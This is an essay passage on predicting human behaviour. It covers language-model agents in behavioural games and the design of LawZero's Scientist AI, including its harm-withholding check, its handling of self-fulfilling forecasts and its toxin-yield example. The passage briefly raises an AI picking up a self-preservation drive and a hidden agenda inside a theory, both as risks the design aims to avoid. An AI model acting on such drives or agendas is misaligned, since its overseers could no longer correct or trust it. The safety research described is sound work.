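Theory can also supply the inputs to a machine-learning model. Liang describes a 2017 study by Plonsky and colleagues that predicted choices between lotteries. Adding simple summaries, such as the difference in average payoff, to the raw prizes and probabilities reduced the squared error by more than 70 percent. Adding 13 features based on earlier research, such as measures of regret, reduced the remaining error by 37 percent.

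A method by Fessler and Kasy averages a theory's estimates with unrestricted ones, giving the theory more weight the better it fits the data. This weight has the same weakness as the weight on planning, because a theory that fits ordinary mornings poorly will count for little even if it is the only part of the model that can predict what people do when a bridge is closed.

Language models are flexible in a different way, because they can take a description of a new situation as input even when an older model has no variable for it. Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, tested whether instructions based on theory help language models predict what people do. They started from a game in which two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels. Players receive what they request, plus 20 more if they ask for exactly one less than the other player. Someone who doesn't think about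 the other player asks for 20. Someone who expects a request of 20 asks for 19, someone who expects 19 asks for 18, and so on. Economists call these steps levels of reasoning. Most of the 108 people in the original experiment asked for 17, 18 or 19.

Without special instructions, OpenAI's GPT-4o asked for 19 in 87 percent of runs. Manning and Horton then wrote ten instructions, most of them describing different levels of reasoning, and looked for the mixture that came closest to the human choices:

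$$\min_{w}\; d\Big(P,\ \sum_\theta w_\theta\,\hat P_\theta\Big), \qquad w_\theta \ge 0,\quad \sum_\theta w_\theta = 1.$$

Here $P$ is the distribution of human choices, $\hat P_\theta$ is the distribution that GPT-4o produces under instruction $\theta$, and $d$ measures the distance between distributions. The best mixture reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch that is zero for a perfect match, from 2.7 to 0.3.

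A mixture of agents with instructions such as "always pick 17" matched the human choices perfectly. But when Manning and Horton tried the agents on two variants of the game with different payoffs, this mixture did worse than GPT-4o without instructions. The mixture based on levels of reasoning reduced the mismatch by 84 and 71 percent in those variants, and by 53 to 73 percent in four new games that 955 people then played.

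For a larger test, they defined 883,320 games by varying the range of numbers, the bonus and the rules for winning it. They drew 1,500 at random and collected usable choices from 4,249 people, about three per game. The table shows how much more probability, on average, the theory-based agents gave to people's actual choices than each alternative did.

| Alternative | Ratio in favor of the theory-based agents |
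|---|---|
| GPT-4o without special instructions | 1.54 |
| Cognitive hierarchy, a standard model of levels of reasoning | 1.48 |
| Nash equilibrium | 1.38 |
| Equal probability for every option | 1.22 |

The agents predicted better than all the alternatives, but those were weak. By this measure, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes, all three did worse than giving every option the same probability (last row). Manning and Horton had registered their comparisons in advance, except the one with the cognitive hierarchy model.

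They suggest that such agents are less vulnerable to the Lucas critique because the agents can reason about a new policy. The experiments don't test this directly, since they fitted the mixture to one game and then kept it fixed, but higher stakes or more practice might lead people to think further ahead. More generally, Liang worries that nothing guarantees a language model's predictions will be consistent across settings, whereas a theory's internal logic ties its predictions together.

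Repeated games show one limit of a fixed mixture. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes play a ten-round game in which four players can keep tokens or contribute them to a common pot. People typically contribute about half their tokens at first and less in later rounds. At every model size, contributions stayed flat or rose, and telling the models which round was the last did not make them contribute less in it.

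These models are much weaker than current ones, but more capable models don't necessarily predict people better. Teo cites a 2025 study in which players tried to guess two-thirds of the average guess. Leading models guessed about 18, while people guessed about 37. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models cooperate surprisingly often in games that reward self-interest and do surprisingly badly in games that require coordination.

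### Does flexibility loosen predictions?

The commuter's case supports the objection. A model that combines habit and planning fits her 100 mornings equally well however it weights the two, so it allows any forecast from 0.10 to 0.90 for the slow bridge. But a pure planning model gives a definite 0.10 only because the modeler has assumed that she replans, so the combined model exposes uncertainty that this assumption hides.

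Researchers can measure how much flexibility a model has. Liang describes two measures that work well together. Completeness is the share of the possible improvement over a simple baseline that a model achieves:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{error}_{\text{baseline}} - \text{error}_{\text{model}}}{\text{error}_{\text{baseline}} - \text{error}_{\text{best possible}}}.$$

Restrictiveness measures how badly a model fits randomly generated data. It is 0 for a model that can fit anything and 1 for a model that fits random data no better than the baseline. Prospect theory is nearly complete for lotteries with two outcomes, but its restrictiveness there is only 0.28. It could also have fitted many patterns that people don't show, so its good fit is weak evidence that it describes how they choose. It rules out more patterns for lotteries with more outcomes, so a good fit there is stronger evidence.

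Yet prospect theory transferred between groups of lotteries more reliably than the black-box methods did, despite its extra parameters. Another case that Liang describes suggests why some additions carry over to new situations. Fudenberg and Liang studied a model in which players choose the best response to an opponent who picks at random. A machine-learning algorithm predicted people's choices better than this model did. In the games where only the algorithm succeeded, people avoided risky options. When Fudenberg and Liang added risk aversion to the simple model, it matched the algorithm's accuracy and also predicted play well in other games. Risk aversion applies to every game, unlike an instruction such as "always pick 17", which describes only choices people have already made.

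## What a scientist AI would need to learn about people

Researchers who model people usually decide in advance whether to include goals, habits or biases, and use data only to fill in the details. A scientist AI would have to learn both what to include and the details from a huge record of what people have written and done. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is still building one, so there are no results to compare with those on drivers or pensions. The published work is a design with mathematical arguments for it.

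### A system that averages over theories

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system with two parts. A world model generates causal theories that explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a question. The system is meant to explain people instead of imitating them, because an AI that imitates people may pick up their drives, such as self-preservation.

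The system keeps many theories at once. Each theory $T$ gets a probability that depends on how well it explains the data $D$ and on its length $L(T)$ in bits:

$$P(T \mid D) \propto 2^{-L(T)}\,P(D \mid T).$$

The system answers a question by averaging the theories' predictions, weighting each by its theory's probability. Suppose two theories explain the data equally well, but only one predicts that an action will cause harm. Ordinary training can leave a neural network confident in either theory, but the average still includes the predicted harm, weighted by the probability of the theory that predicts it.

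*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) made the design more formal. A network called the predictor estimates how probable one statement is given others. A second network, the explainer, proposes unobserved facts that could account for the data. Training pushes the predictor toward the probabilities that follow from a fixed dataset and never rewards it for what happens after people receive an answer.

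### What people say and what they want

Suppose the commuter tells a radio reporter that she always takes the fastest route. Before training, a step called contextualization turns her sentence into a record that a commuter said this to a reporter on a certain date. The record is true even if she was mistaken or boasting. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues call such a record a communication act and reserve a separate factual form for direct measurements, outputs of computations and proven results. A traffic camera's count of cars would presumably qualify as a measurement.

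When someone makes a claim, the explainer has to include the claim's truth among the possible causes of the person making it, and can add others, such as the speaker's intentions. In a 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Bengio compared this to the work of a psychologist, who tries to understand why a person said something without necessarily believing it. He also acknowledged that communication acts are usually the only data about what people want.

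But text is better evidence about people than about most other things. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues point out in *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview, that a large number of claims that the Earth is flat would teach the system about the people making them, not about the Earth. A forecaster needs that kind of evidence to answer questions about people.

The 2026 paper classes intentions, thoughts and beliefs as unobservable, so the system can only infer how probable they are. Nobody can observe whether the commuter wants a short drive, but the data and the prior determine whether the probability that she does is below 0.6. The paper counts the predictor as accurate if it gets such statements about probability right. This is a reasonable standard of honesty, but a system could meet it perfectly and still produce nothing useful about the slow bridge.

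### People as programs

Theories in the 2026 design are structural causal models. They cover far too many variables to list the equations, so each theory is a computer program that takes the name of a variable and returns the function that determines its value. A program can contain a planner, a table of habits or a mixture of the two, so any of the models of the commuter can be written in this format.

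Bengio and colleagues require every future variable to share its function with some past variable, much as the laws of physics apply at all times. They don't discuss habits, but the commuter's case suggests that several different functions could meet this requirement. If the fixed function is "take the bridge nine times in ten", she repeats her routine. If it is "prefer the faster route, with this much noise", she replans. If it is a rule for how habits grow and fade, her behavior changes gradually while the rule stays the same.

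### Forecasts that change behavior

A published forecast can change what people do. The 2026 design therefore treats releasing an answer as an intervention that can affect the future but not the past.

Suppose a traffic service publishes the probability $q$ that the tunnel will jam tomorrow. If drivers replan, a high number keeps some of them away, so let the chance of a jam be $0.8 - 0.6q$. A forecast of 0.8 would then prove wrong, because it would lower the chance to 0.32. Bengio and colleagues look for an answer that remains correct after its release:

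$$q = Q\big(\text{jam} \mid do(\text{release } q)\big),$$

where $Q$ is the predictor's estimate. Here the solution is 0.5. If drivers ignore the forecast and repeat their routines, the chance stays at 0.8 and so does the consistent answer. With even odds on the two accounts of drivers, it is about 0.62. The system therefore needs a model of drivers just to decide which number to publish.

Some questions have several consistent answers because a forecast can affect the outcome. For example, forecasting a bank run might cause one. When this happens, the software around the predictor selects an answer using explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the answer with less predicted harm.

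### A safety check that depends on people's reactions

Before releasing an answer, the software also asks the predictor about an event $H$ that the designers consider harmful. It compares the probability of $H$ if the answer is released with the probability if the system gives no answer, and withholds the answer if

$$\operatorname{logit} Q\big(H \mid c, do(\text{release } q)\big) - \operatorname{logit} Q\big(H \mid c, do(\text{release nothing})\big) \ge \alpha.$$

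Here $c$ is the context, $\alpha$ is a threshold that the designers choose, and logit turns a probability into log-odds.

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether a procedure would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55 percent chance that it would. It then estimates a 30 percent chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the system withholds it. The first estimate is about chemistry, but the second depends largely on the user. He may want the toxin or may be checking the safety of his laboratory, and the figure could encourage him to try the procedure or look for a better one.

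LawZero doesn't consider the effects of an answer a special problem, because they are just more causal chains to model. But Fornasiere and colleagues write that ensuring accurate evaluation of hypothetical questions about the system's own outputs "remains an open problem".

Neither account singles out models of people as the hard part, but a small example suggests that they often will be. Suppose the system is about to announce that the bridge will be slow tomorrow, and the harm is a tunnel jam so bad that ambulances can't get through. The chance of such a jam is 1 percent without the announcement. With it, the chance rises to 10 percent if drivers replan and stays at 1 percent if they repeat their routines. If the system gives these two possibilities equal weight, the average is 5.5 percent, and the log-odds rise by 1.75. If $\alpha$ is 1, the system withholds the announcement whenever it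 gives replanning a weight above about 0.19. A network that had settled on drivers repeating their routines would release the announcement, so averaging makes the check more cautious in this case.

Averaging helps only if some theory includes the harmful reaction. Suppose the system publishes a 10 percent chance of ice on the bridge, and a driver concludes that the road is safe. A model in which everyone plans with correct beliefs would miss the danger, because the forecast gave the driver a false belief. The 2026 paper also describes a check on a mental-health chatbot, where the harm comes from the chatbot gradually making healthy users vulnerable over many exchanges. A model of users with fixed aims and beliefs could not represent that process.

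People can also learn from the system's silence. If it answers when a toxin procedure would fail but withholds its answer when the procedure would work, a user who knows this can take silence to mean that the procedure would work. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding is the cautious option and leave the exceptions for separate analysis. They also acknowledge that many answers could each pass the check but together have a large effect. For example, telling one driver that the tunnel is faster is harmless, but telling 5,000 drivers separately could jam it.

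Their safety theorem doesn't cover mistakes about people that result from poor data. It bounds the probability that training produces a predictor whose errors combine to let a particular harm through, and it measures danger by the probabilities that follow from the dataset, not by what actually happens. They treat it as a separate question whether the dataset contains enough information to recognize the relevant hazards. A system with no hidden aims could therefore satisfy the theorem and still release a harmful answer because it was wrong about how people would react.

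### Averaging two models of the commuter

Bengio and colleagues don't apply their method to a case like the commuter's, but the calculation is simple. When she knows that the bridge takes 30 minutes, the replanning model gives a probability of 0.10 that she takes it and the repetition model gives 0.90. Both fit her ordinary mornings equally well. If the two start with equal weight, the forecast is

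$$0.5 \times 0.10 + 0.5 \times 0.90 = 0.50.$$

Now suppose the record includes one earlier morning when she knew about the same delay and took the tunnel. This had a probability of 0.9 under the replanning model and 0.1 under the repetition model, so the odds become 9 to 1 in favor of replanning. The new forecast is $0.9 \times 0.10 + 0.1 \times 0.90 = 0.18$. The table shows how other additions to the record would change the original forecast.

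| Addition to the record | Odds, replanning to repetition | Probability that she takes the slow bridge |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 more ordinary mornings | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| A delay she knew about, when she switched | 9 to 1 | 0.18 |
| A delay she knew about, when she didn't switch | 1 to 9 | 0.82 |
| A delay she had an even chance of knowing about, when she switched | 5 to 1 | 0.23 |
| A delay she had an even chance of knowing about, when she didn't switch | 5 to 9 | 0.61 |
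| A morning when police sent every car to the tunnel | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |

More computing power wouldn't change the original 0.50 either, because it brings the predictor closer to the probabilities the data support but adds no data.

### What the data must contain

The 2026 paper requires the dataset to be informative, meaning that as it grows, it must eventually reveal as much about the true causal model as all observable facts could. The paper doesn't list what evidence about people would meet this requirement, but the commuter's case suggests several kinds.

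The first is behavior in varied environments. In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues rank possible experiments by how much they should reduce uncertainty about which theory is right. With two theories, the expected gain from one observation is

$$I = H(\text{outcome}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[H(\text{outcome} \mid T_1) + H(\text{outcome} \mid T_2)\big],$$

where $H$ measures uncertainty in bits and the theories start with equal weight. An ordinary morning gives 0 bits, and so does snow that slows both routes equally. A morning with a 25-minute bridge gives 0.15 bits, because the replanning model predicts an even split and the repetition model still predicts 0.90. A 30-minute bridge gives 0.53. Settling the matter completely would take 1 bit.

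A change of cue can help distinguish the models even if travel times stay the same. Suppose roadworks take the commuter around her usual junction. The repetition model now gives each route a probability of 0.50, while the replanning model still gives the bridge 0.90. If she takes the bridge on nine of ten such mornings, the odds in favor of replanning rise to about 40 to 1.

The data must also show what people knew. In the table, her switch is much weaker evidence if we don't know whether she had heard about the delay.

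Natural experiments, such as the London Underground strike, are useful because they disrupt people's routines for reasons unrelated to how those people make decisions. By contrast, if only flexible people travel in bad weather, records of snowy days will exaggerate how readily everyone replans. Good records of other people can partly replace records of the commuter herself. If 74 percent of similar drivers switched during an earlier delay that they knew about, the two models together imply that 80 percent of them replan. Using 80 percent as the initial probability that she replans, the forecast for her is 0.26, and it falls to 0.12 if she switched once herself.

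Finally, the system needs evidence of how people respond to its answers. The 2026 paper suggests creating small situations in which a published prediction affects the outcome, then adding the results to the dataset.

### How much of this is in text?

Text covers a wide range of environments, including strikes, new taxes, price changes and accidents that no research program could arrange. It also includes reports of experiments on habit and planning. But much of this material gives only group averages, not individual responses.

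Text also overrepresents whatever people bother to write about. Suppose 1,000 drivers know about a slow bridge and half switch to another route. If 20 percent of those who switch post about it online, but only 2 percent of those who don't, about 91 percent of the posts will describe switching. A scientist AI could in principle correct for this, because it treats each post as an event with causes, and switching can be one of them. It would still need other evidence, such as traffic counts, to find out how many drivers said nothing.

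Evidence about knowledge is patchier. A driver may write that she only learned of the closure at the barrier, but most drivers leave no record of what they knew. Evidence about cues is probably the scarcest, since someone who turns at a familiar junction without thinking has little reason to mention the junction.

People's explanations of their own behavior are another difficulty. Suppose the commuter says she takes the bridge because it is faster, and that 80 percent of people who plan would say this, compared with 40 percent of people who act from habit. Her remark favors replanning by only 2 to 1, which lowers the forecast probability that she will take the bridge when it is slow from 0.50 to 0.37. Switching routes once during a delay she knows about would be much stronger evidence. Repeating the remark ten times would add little, because one belief about herself could explain all ten.

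A system trained only on text would therefore probably learn more about people's reasons than about what triggers their habits. The design also accepts measurements, so records such as travel-card data or pension enrollments could fill some of the gap.

### Do short explanations favor goals?

A preference for short theories can favor goals when there are many situations to explain, because a single aim can cover them all, while a table of habits needs an entry for each. For the commuter's record alone, it favors the habit, because "takes the bridge nine times in ten" is shorter than a description of a planner with travel times and a sensitivity to delay. If the planner needs 10 more bits, it starts at odds of 1 to 1,024, and she would have to switch routes during four delays in a row that she knew about before the planner became more probable.

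A theory of everyone would already contain the travel times and would have to describe the planner only once. Each additional person would add only the few bits needed to describe their aims. But the theory can also state once a general rule for how habits form and use it for everyone. Simplicity therefore favors general rules over long lists, whether the rules are about goals or habits. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that simplicity also doesn't reliably pick out the right combination of planner and aims.

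Limited computing power also affects which theories the system would use. In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues expect it to favor theories that need less computation, much as chemists use approximations instead of solving the equations of quantum physics for large molecules. This could lead the system to describe people by their goals rather than their neurons. It could also lead the system to model people as repeating past behavior rather than planning, because repetition takes less computation to simulate and gives good predictions on most days.

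Bengio and colleagues argue that the system should give little weight to a hidden agenda inside a theory, because the agenda would take extra bits and computation without improving the theory's predictions. They see this as a safety benefit. The same penalty on extra bits and computation applies to accurate models of people's plans. These models can make up for the penalty by explaining behavior during disruptions, but disruptions are rare, so this may not be enough unless training gives them enough weight. This drawback is an inference from the proposal, not a conclusion that Bengio and colleagues draw.

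### Aims and the processes behind them

A scientist AI would need to describe people at several levels, because a statement like "she wants a short drive" may summarize many facts about her memory, habits and brain. Bengio and colleagues expect to need a formalism that handles abstraction better, but say this is outside the scope of their 2026 paper.

They illustrate the difficulty with two causal models, one that determines an object's mass in pounds from its mass in kilograms and one that does the reverse. No data can distinguish the two models, yet they predict different results from interventions. In the first model, intervening on the number of pounds leaves the number of kilograms unchanged, which is impossible.

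Aims may raise the same problem. Suppose someone asks what the commuter would do if she stopped caring about time. Changing her aim changes her route if the model treats the aim as a cause of the processes behind her choice, but not if it treats the aim as a summary of them. It would be more sensible to change the processes to match the new aim, but there may be many ways to do that, and they may lead to different routes. Research on causal abstraction addresses this kind of problem, though the 2026 design doesn't yet include a solution.

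### Objections and replies

One objection is that a system can't learn causes just by reading, since data without interventions leave many causal questions open. The reply is that much of what it reads describes interventions people have made, and that assumptions can rule out some of the remaining models. For example, the 2026 design doesn't allow causes to come later than their effects. The 2025 proposal also has people carry out experiments that the system suggests. This reply works well for questions like those people have already tested, but less well for reactions to a new kind of AI, because nobody has encountered it yet.

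A second objection is that the meaning of unobserved variables might drift. The system might use the statement "she wants a short drive" to represent something slightly different, such as whether she would say she wants one. Bengio (2025) named this problem when asked which part of the plan might prove hardest, in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk about getting AI systems to reveal what they know. He had arguments that it would not happen but could not completely rule it out.

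The main argument against drift in meaning is that the same words have to fit measurements, paraphrases, contradictions and other evidence across many contexts, so a distorted meaning should make the system's explanations worse. This is more convincing for statements about chemistry than for statements about aims, because nobody can observe aims directly and different aims often fit the same behavior equally well. Bengio suggests designing tests for drift. One test for aims would be to check whether the system's estimate of what people want predicts what they do after a price or a route changes, even when they say something different.

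A good model of people could also help someone manipulate them. In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could use the system to model voters and tailor propaganda, and they rely on the safety check and on laws to limit this. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a public version should refuse questions about how agents behave. The public could not then ask whether the commuter would take the tunnel, though the system would still have to predict reactions like hers to check its answers to other users.
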